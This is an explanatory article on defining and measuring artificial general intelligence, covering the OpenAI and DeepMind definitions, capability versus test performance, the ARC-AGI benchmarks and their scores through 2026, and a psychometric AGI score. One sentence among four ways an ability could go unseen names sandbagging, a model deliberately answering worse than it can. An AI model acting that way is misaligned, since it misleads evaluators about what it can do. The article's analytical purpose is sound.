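# Tests and signs of general intelligence in AI, and whether it could exist undetected

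## What general intelligence means, and four ways an ability can go unseen

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the breadth and level of a capable human across most cognitive tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. People have meant different things by it ever since. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that those who think AGI has arrived and those who think it is decades away often argue from overlapping evidence. They disagree partly about what the term means and partly about an inference that is easy to overlook, from what a system did in a test to what it is able to do.

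### How a model gets a score

Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The model takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which software converts into the probability that the token comes next. Developers first run the model over an enormous amount of text, repeatedly adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Then they train it further. People compare pairs of answers and the developer shifts the model towards the kind they prefer, or a program checks answers to problems, such as mathematics problems, and the developer reinforces whatever led to the correct ones. In ordinary use the parameters then mostly stay fixed, and anything the model picks up during a task is stored in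 the text it is processing.

Someone sets a task by writing a prompt. Software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model scores the possible next tokens. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. For longer tasks, the software also lets the model run code, search the web, keep notes or call on other models. All of this together is the test setup, or harness.

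A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with each other and with humans. The rule may be an answer key, a program that runs the code the model wrote, or a human grader. Scoring rules can give misleading results. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, cite a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to have got worse at a coding task between two updates. It had only changed how it formatted its code, and the scoring rule could not handle the new format. A benchmark is saturated once the best systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, a 2026 paper, reports that transcripts from saturated benchmarks still contain signs of how capable a model is, in some domains in its reasoning and tool use, though not in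 its messages.

A test score can be credited to the model alone or to the whole system around it. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its parts and people will use it as a whole anyway. They admit that this awkwardly makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Harding and Sharadin count only the function itself as the model and treat everything else as background conditions, like the lighting in an exam room. But they regard this as a convention, and suggest that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all their tests may as well count as part of the model. Either approach is workable, but a score reported with only the model's name is not enough, because the same model may score differently in another setup.

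### Two definitions without a test

The best-known definition comes from the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT: AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the same charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and start helping. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were also due to end once OpenAI reached AGI, until the two companies removed that condition in April 2026, according to Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026). The contract reportedly had its own test for AGI, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. The charter's wording still stands, but the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that same month put less weight on AGI, according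 to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and in September its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (the range of tasks it can do) and defines five levels of depth. A Level 1 system, "Emerging", is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. (The 2025 update renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".) Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a narrow Superhuman system, while the chatbots of 2023 were general Emerging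 systems.

Three of their choices matter for what follows. They count what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They leave out physical work but give weight to metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They also count potential, so a system able to do a job qualifies even if law or habit keeps it out of that job. They criticize the charter partly for this reason, since a system's economic value shows up only once somebody puts it to work. They also object that parts of intelligence have no obvious price.

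The two definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same machine. Suppose a system called Ledger does bookkeeping, programming, contract drafting and many other jobs better than nearly all the people who do them for a living. It runs for weeks without supervision, and the jobs it can do account for 60 per cent of all wages. But Ledger cannot learn a card game from an explanation and a few practice hands, and it carries on confidently when a task is beyond its ability. Ledger is AGI under the charter's definition. On the DeepMind scale, it has many expert and virtuoso narrow skills but is barely above Level 1 as a general system.

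If Ledger were retrained to reach the 60th percentile of skilled adults on practically every cognitive task, including card games, but had to stop every few minutes until a person told it to continue, both classifications would reverse. It would be a Competent AGI, since Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, but it would not meet the charter's definition, which requires a system to be highly autonomous. So neither definition is stricter in every respect. This fits a little awkwardly with how Morris and colleagues match the charter's AGI to their Level 4, as though the two definitions differed only in the level of performance they require.

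Morris and colleagues do not settle which tasks their levels should cover or what share of them a system must pass, though they think the share is very high but probably not 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also propose levels of generality, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports their objection that two categories, "narrow" and "general", are too few to describe breadth. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a way to measure some of this. They list ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would report the percentage of a human sample that the system outperforms on each. But their sample is adults with at least an upper secondary education, while the levels refer to skilled adults. For many tasks the sample is easier to outperform, so a system could beat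 its median and still fall short of Level 2.

Aguilera Briones finds that most definitions of AGI contain implicit parameters, including which humans AI is compared with, which tasks count, and under what conditions of access and effort. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested one strong claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based purely on task performance supported it. Definitions based on levels of capability, on human intelligence tests, and on François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills did not. The result for the economic family was inconclusive because evidence that AI was replacing labour was lacking. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but his results make it hard to believe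 that better test scores alone will settle the argument.

### What a model did and what it can do

Morris and colleagues offer a simple way to show that a system is *not* an AGI at some level, which is to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But failing a test doesn't prove that a system cannot do a task. A test records performance, which is what a system did on one occasion under one setup. Capability is what it can do under suitable conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it happen.

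The philosophers Harding and Sharadin connect the two using an old idea about human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it tried. More fully, a model is able to do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which, across many instances of the task, its output succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task.

That clause about explanation is all they mean by "trying", and it requires no wishes or intentions in the machine. They suggest a behavioural test for it. Suppose a model is asked for 23 + 34 and answers 57. If it is adding, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Now suppose the prompt began with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The answer is still correct, but it stays at 57 when the numbers change, so the best explanation is that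 the model is repeating a number. An evaluator should discard such outputs, whether right or wrong, before counting successes. They acknowledge that the test has limits. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, and no behavioural test can separate two abilities that always produce the same behaviour. In such cases, evaluators may need to examine the model's internal workings.

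Harding and Sharadin deny that a single success proves a capability, and simple probability shows that one result, good or bad, is consistent with a wide range of abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on how models learn to reason, sorts tasks by the probability P that the model solves them within a given amount of computation. A correct answer is practically impossible when P is below a tiny threshold ε and reliable when P is above a higher threshold δ. Between the two are tasks the model sometimes solves. A model with P at 0.1 will still succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), while a model with P at 0.8 will fail a single try one time in five.

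Some single successes, however, are much stronger evidence of ability than others. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular answer of 100 tokens is 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰, so luck is not a serious explanation for a long correct answer. A more realistic concern is that the model copied the answer or used a shortcut. Harding and Sharadin describe a language model that did well on tests of logical inference largely by following crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They also describe how GPT-4 had memorised much of a dataset meant to test causal reasoning. Evaluators call it contamination when test questions or close copies of them are in the training data. A long, correct answer that existed nowhere before shows that the model could do that task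 in that setup, but does not yet show that it could do another task like it.

Failure is weaker evidence because a capability only has to appear under "some set of background conditions". An evaluator can establish a capability by finding one setup in which the model reliably succeeds at what it tries, but ruling it out would require every setup to fail, and nobody can run them all. In practice, evaluators spend a limited time on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance with better prompts, tools, memory or a little further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score they measured and the score better elicitation would have reached. Its size is usually unknown because measuring it would take that better elicitation. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison may need a different setup for each model, whichever suits it best, but many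 benchmarks hold the setup fixed.

Their analysis also separates whether a model attempts a task from whether the attempt succeeds, and a prompt can change either. A few worked examples can get the model to attempt the right task, and telling it to reason step by step raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Training can affect the attempts alone, and they argue that this is mostly what happens when developers use human feedback to stop a model from producing hate speech. The model seldom tries any more, but they think it keeps the capability, because the right prompt or a little retraining brings the behaviour back. Training so thorough that no prompt produces an attempt is a harder case. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of that model, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and suggest counting only actions that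 the model has some real probability of taking.

### Four ways an ability can go unseen

There are four quite different ways an AI system could have general intelligence, or a large part of it, without the world knowing.

The ability may be in plain view without anyone recognising it as general intelligence, because people disagree about what would count or expect it to look different. Similarly, a birdwatcher whose guidebook shows only the male of a species may see a female and not recognise it.

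An ability can also go unseen because the evaluators did not give the model the prompts, tools or time it needed to succeed. Similarly, someone who takes an eye test without their glasses fails to read letters they can read with them on.

The model may also hold the ability back by giving worse answers than it could give in the same setup, which researchers call sandbagging.

Finally, the developer may know about the ability while outsiders do not, because the model is still unreleased or the results are private.

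## ARC-AGI: puzzles that must be learned on the spot

Ledger, the imaginary bookkeeping system that cannot learn a card game, has many skills but little ability to acquire new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a machine's skills reveal little about its intelligence. With enough training data or hand-coded knowledge, a system can reach almost any level at a fixed task and still be helpless when the task changes.

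In people, skill is usually good evidence of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that would also have helped them learn many other things. A chess program may have acquired its skill differently. The writer Pamela McCorduck had complained that whenever a computer masters something, critics object that "that's not thinking". Chollet used this difference to argue that the critics had a point, because the program's skill showed the intelligence of the researchers who built it.

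He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The definition accounts for the range of tasks, how much they differ from anything the system has prepared for, how much knowledge it starts with and how much practice it gets. If two systems reach the same skill on the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. A speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, doubts that this covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it, which is enough to base a test on.

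### Two grid puzzles and a game

To compare machines with people on these terms, a test has to rely on knowledge that both can be expected to have. Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, relies on what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of ideas that seem to be innate or nearly so. Examples are that objects hold together and can collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things move because they are pursuing a goal. The puzzles contain no words, digits or conventions such as green for "go".

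Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each an input and its output, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, the first input has two blue outlines, a large closed one on the left and a small one on the right with a gap in its edge. In the output, the large outline is filled with yellow and the small one is unchanged. The rule might be to fill closed shapes, large shapes, or shapes on the left. In the second pair, the closed outline is the small one on the right, and that one is filled, so only the first rule fits both pairs. The test input has five irregular outlines, and the test-taker must produce the whole output grid.

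ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. An invented example might show outlines in several colours and a strip in one corner that pairs each outline colour with a fill colour. The test-taker has to work out that the strip is a key, and then that any shape with a gap in its outline is removed before the others are filled. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, which runs the benchmarks.

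ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the still grids with 135 small games, or "environments". The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning, and AI models are told little more in their prompt than that they are playing a game and should win. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

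In the game code-named cd82, for instance, one key rotates a container and another pours paint from it. A small picture sits in the top left corner. A player has to find out what the keys do, guess that the picture is a target to copy, and see that the container's angle decides where the paint goes. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an attempt by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7. By its fourth move the model had noted that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the picture. Of eleven people who tried the game, eight finished it.

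### Scoring by the number of moves

The scoring of ARC-AGI-3 follows Chollet's definition in rewarding efficiency. For each level that it finishes, a model gets

level score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that also takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. (In official runs the foundation stops a model at five times the human median, so the slowest of these would run out of moves at 50 and get nothing.) Only moves in the game count as actions. A model may reason for as long as it likes between them.

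The baseline comes from about ten members of the public per game, each playing once. For each level, ARC Prize ranks those who finished by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, so the third-best player sets the baseline when four or five finish. No level can score more than 115 per cent. The launch rules were stricter, with the second-best player as the baseline and a cap of 100 per cent. ARC Prize changed them in April 2026, and its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, and a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 per cent overall. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

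Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A model that finished only the first four levels, at half the human efficiency, would get (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / 15, or about 17 per cent. A model that finished every level of every game but always needed three times as many moves as the baseline would score 11 per cent. A model can therefore score low by using too many moves as well as by failing levels, so a score of 8 per cent does not mean that it solved 8 per cent of the games.

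The human side of the comparison also needs care. The foundation states that people can solve 100 per cent of the environments, meaning that at least two people solved each one. In its figures for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game solved it, but only two out of fourteen solved one of the hardest. The private games, on which models get their official scores, are harder. momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, likens the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI to "p-hacking", or adjusting an analysis until it gives the wanted result. The baseline uses only the players who succeeded, and no average human score is reported alongside it.

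The complaint about the headline is fair. But the gap at launch was real, since a person who finished four games in ten at an ordinary pace would have scored far above 1 per cent. The testers may also have been capable of more than they showed, which would be an elicitation gap in humans. They had 90 minutes to play as many games as they liked and earned $5 for each success on top of a fixed fee. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, so some testers probably moved on to an easier game.

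A human score of "100 per cent" on ARC-AGI-2 means something similar. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports no known case of anyone solving all 120 of the puzzles that the foundation uses to score AI systems.

### Scores from 2020 to December 2026

AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the benchmarks, puts performance below that level until 2024. Making language models larger did not help much. Models improved when they could adapt during the test, either by training further on the puzzle's own examples or by reasoning at length before answering, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did.

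Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose much faster. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that o3 scored 3 per cent. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2 per cent, and on 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Several models from three companies now score above 93 per cent, so the benchmark is close to saturated.

The top score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months. In the standard setup, every model gets the same prompt and no added tools, and can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. At the launch in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5 per cent in this setup. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, which Alberto Romero, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called scandalously bad compared with people and scandalously good compared with the 0.43 per cent of OpenAI's previous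 model. He added that if the trend held, the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in early September. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

These scores are not perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the foundation reworded its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to pass notes to the next turn, and did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The launch prompt had already told models, less directly, that their replies would carry over. A few of the early scores might have been slightly higher with the new wording, but most of the rise came after the prompt changed.

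The way the models play has also changed. The foundation reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both scored under 1 per cent, and found that they often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and played it that way. By contrast, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a model that wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game's state and plan its moves.

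Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This comparison presumably comes from the foundation's other run, in which Astra kept its reasoning from one move to the next and scored 99.9 per cent, because a model that efficient could hardly have averaged 62.7 per cent in the standard setup. At least when it could keep its reasoning, Astra learned these games in fewer moves than most of the people who finished them.

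The foundation also runs an annual contest, in which the systems have to work offline and the winners publish their code. On 4 December 2026 it announced this year's results. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles, against 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner, and that a team from Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 per cent. Three other teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed. (Faisal gives Fable 5.2's score on the standard setup as 81.2 per cent, slightly above Mowshowitz's figure.)

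### What a high score is evidence of

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is hard to explain by copying. The 110 private games are not on the web, and their designers rejected ideas that were too close to existing video games or to each other. They considered two games probably too alike if one program could play both while being much shorter than two separate programs. Blind search does not explain the scores either. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries tried as many actions as possible, hoping to hit on a winning combination, but the scoring squares efficiency, which leaves little credit for that method. The official leaderboard is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the games, and these same models also write software and contracts.

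So the models are learning something quickly during the test. It is less clear whether they would learn other things as quickly, because the games are unusually tidy problems. A short computer program contains all of a game's rules, nothing changes until the player acts, and it is always clear whether a level is finished. Someone starting a new job has none of these advantages. Aguilera Briones objects that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle risks measuring aptitude at that class rather than general intelligence.

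The foundation's own account of reasoning models gives the objection some support. In March, its *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued that developers can automate any domain in which a model has enough background knowledge and gets exact feedback on whether it is right, and that the models remain weak outside such domains. A game with a definite win condition provides exact feedback. Someone who accepted this account could therefore still believe, after Fable 5.2's score of 79 per cent, that the models are weak outside those domains, though they would have to admit that the models need much less background knowledge of a particular game than they had seemed to.

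Training on similar puzzles is the more serious worry. A laboratory can have a model write and solve millions of ARC-style puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that worked. The hidden puzzles would still technically be new, but the model would have practised on puzzles much like nearly all of them. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, intentionally or not. One clue is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think knew the number code that ARC files use for colours. Its reasoning correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the test prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

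For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence that models trained on similar puzzles is only circumstantial. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games had become public, so it could have trained the model on games like them. ARC Prize credits the model's jump in score to stronger logical reasoning. Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, in effect tests the two explanations. On Witness, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the genre, but Witness cannot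 identify what Anthropic trained the model on. The results also cover only one benchmark and one model, and predate the highest ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Small, specialised systems can solve some of the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, got 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles with a program that has no neural network and searches for short rules that fit the examples. Neither system is generally intelligent, so a moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence of generality by itself. Even Chen's 91.25 per cent comes from a system built for the contest. The same score from a general-purpose model would be stronger evidence, provided that its developer did not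 tailor it to the test, which outsiders usually cannot check.

All of this stems from a mismatch between Chollet's definition of intelligence and the way ARC-AGI-3 measures it. The definition takes into account everything a system knew and practised before it reached a given skill, but the score counts only the moves it makes once the game has started. A model trained on a million lookalike games needs fewer moves in the test and looks more efficient, though by Chollet's definition the training has only added skill. The score also leaves out computation. Astra's run on the standard setup cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or some $475 a game, while the human testers cost the foundation roughly $15 to $20 a game.

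The human testers also had prior experience. A tester in San Francisco has spent decades handling objects and has very likely played a video game. The games are designed to avoid drawing on this experience, but they cannot eliminate its influence. Nobody therefore knows the total experience on either side well enough to compute the quantity that Chollet defined. The benchmark can still compare how fast a model and a person learn to handle a small unfamiliar world, each with whatever preparation they already have. On that comparison, the best models were nowhere near human level in March and are now at or above it, at least when they can keep their reasoning between moves.

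### Moving goalposts, and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize does not take success on one of its benchmarks as proof of AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of puzzles or games covers only a small part of that. When it released its human data in April 2026, leading models had more or less mastered ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but the foundation wrote that "we do not yet have AGI", citing their results on its new games as evidence. Models' later results on those games would not support that statement.

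The ARC-AGI series brings out a harder test whenever AI passes the last one, which invites McCorduck's complaint about moving goalposts. The foundation more or less agrees that they move. It says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and since that gap changes as AI improves, each version has to test for whatever is still missing. Its definition of AGI, however, is still close to the one Chollet wrote in 2019. This seems a reasonable way to run a research programme, and it has repeatedly turned up tasks that people could manage and machines could not. But although a bad score can show that a system falls short of the definition, a good score only removes one reason for thinking so. The series would probably provide positive evidence of AGI only if its designers tried hard to find a new gap and failed.

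They have not reached that point. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for release in the first quarter of 2027, and that it will address an "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation. It may matter a good deal how the foundation scores inventions and what it uses as a human baseline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, says every version so far has followed the principle "easy for humans, hard for AI". Most people can work out within 20 minutes that a container pours paint, but far fewer could come up with a new idea in that time, and a test that most people fail would not measure the gap between AI and ordinary human ability.

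## An AGI score built from human intelligence tests

ARC's puzzles and games mainly test one skill, working out unfamiliar rules, whereas intelligence tests for people usually combine very different tasks. The reason goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. For instance, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head.

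Psychologists study this pattern with factor analysis, which they use to look for a few underlying quantities that would explain which test scores rise and fall together across many people. Suppose vocabulary scores closely track general knowledge scores, shape rotation scores closely track maze-solving scores, and all four are loosely related. The analysis would sort the tests into two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial, with a general factor above them. In people, the general factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

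Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after three psychologists, combines decades of this work into a three-level hierarchy. The general factor is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems or processing visual information are in the middle, and narrow abilities are at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in a well-known version of the theory. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory at least loosely. Psychologists still disagree about what the general factor is. It may reflect a single property of the brain, or it may appear only because different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small mental processes.

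### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the theory into a score for AI in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as AI with at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and at least the same skill in each. They chose ten abilities based on the theory's broad ones, made each worth 10 per cent of the score, and counted a score of 100 per cent as AGI. They then scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

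| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From spelling to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information for days | 0 | 0 |
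| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts and ideas fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tests are easy for people. To test memory storage, the tester introduces several fictional people with a few details about each. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and in a new session, the tester asks which of them was the botanist. To test accurate recall, the tester might ask what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never happened. A model fails if it invents such a campaign.

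The reasoning tests include Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. The puzzles are given in two forms, as pictures and as written descriptions. For each form, a model earns one point if it reaches the human median, or two if it reaches the 90th percentile. Another reasoning test involves sorting cards by a hidden rule. The test-taker learns only whether each card went in the right pile, and has to notice when the rule changes. A model earns one point for making fewer than 15 errors, which GPT-5 failed to do.

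The framework specifies tasks and lets graders use the best tests available for each. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but two careful graders could reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no margin of error. A gap of two or three points between two models may therefore not reflect a real difference, though a gap of 30 probably does.

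The profile of scores is more informative than the total. Thirteen of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from mathematics and reasoning, and ten came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. The scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change. Researchers call a profile like this jagged, or uneven. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the same word in February 2026. He pointed out that models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad still make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

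Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a model's strong abilities can hide its weak ones. A model that cannot remember last week's conversation can seem to if someone pastes it into the prompt, and a model with unreliable recall can look facts up on the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions". The workarounds are useful, but a prompt that has to hold weeks of experience takes a lot of computation to process and is hard for the model to use well.

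### No official score for 2026

Newer models have no official scores. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the original figures. Any current total would be a guess, but some of the gaps have clearly narrowed.

Reasoning is the clearest case. Hendrycks and colleagues connect their pattern puzzles to ARC-AGI and their card-sorting test to ARC-AGI-3, and the best models have gone from almost nothing to near or above human level on those games. It would be surprising if they still failed to notice a rule change in a card game. The evidence about vision is less direct. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2025 that poor visual reasoning limited what AI could do on a computer screen. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has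 since reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. It also found that nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Memory storage is harder to judge. In February, Hassabis still described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", meaning that they do not keep learning from experience after release. But a system that saves notes during one conversation and reads them at the start of the next could probably name the botanist after 48 hours. Hendrycks and colleagues require testers to switch off external tools for these tests, and a grader might well count a notes file as one. Burnell and colleagues, who test the whole system with its built-in parts, would presumably count the notes as part of its memory. The same product's score could differ by up to ten points depending on which view the grader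 takes.

### One zero among ten scores

GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is an arithmetic mean, so a ten in mathematics can make up for a zero in memory. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would put its general intelligence at 0 per cent because its memory score is zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable setting *p*:

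average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

where s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting *p* to 1 gives the ordinary average, and lowering it makes weak scores count for more. As *p* approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the still stricter harmonic mean. For a system with just two abilities, at 90 and 10 per cent, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18 per cent. Fourati computes the average for every *p* between −1 and 1 and takes the mean of the results. GPT-4 gets 7 per cent and GPT-5 gets 24 per cent. (Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, which makes little difference.)

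The argument for this is that abilities depend on each other, so a very weak one limits the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 per cent but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10 to 18 per cent depending on the version, are closer to 24 per cent than to 57. That match now looks like a coincidence. The puzzles don't require remembering anything for two days, and leading models have since passed 93 per cent on them. But a system with a true zero for memory could not get more than about 36 per cent on the coherence measure, even if its other nine scores were perfect.

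The measure is also extremely sensitive to scores near zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from collapsing. Without that change, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero, not the 16 per cent the paper reports, and its coherence score would be about 22 per cent. Raising its memory score from 0 to 1 per cent would then lift the coherence score to about 36 per cent, which seems too large a gain for so small an improvement. Perfecting all nine other abilities instead would raise the score by the same amount.

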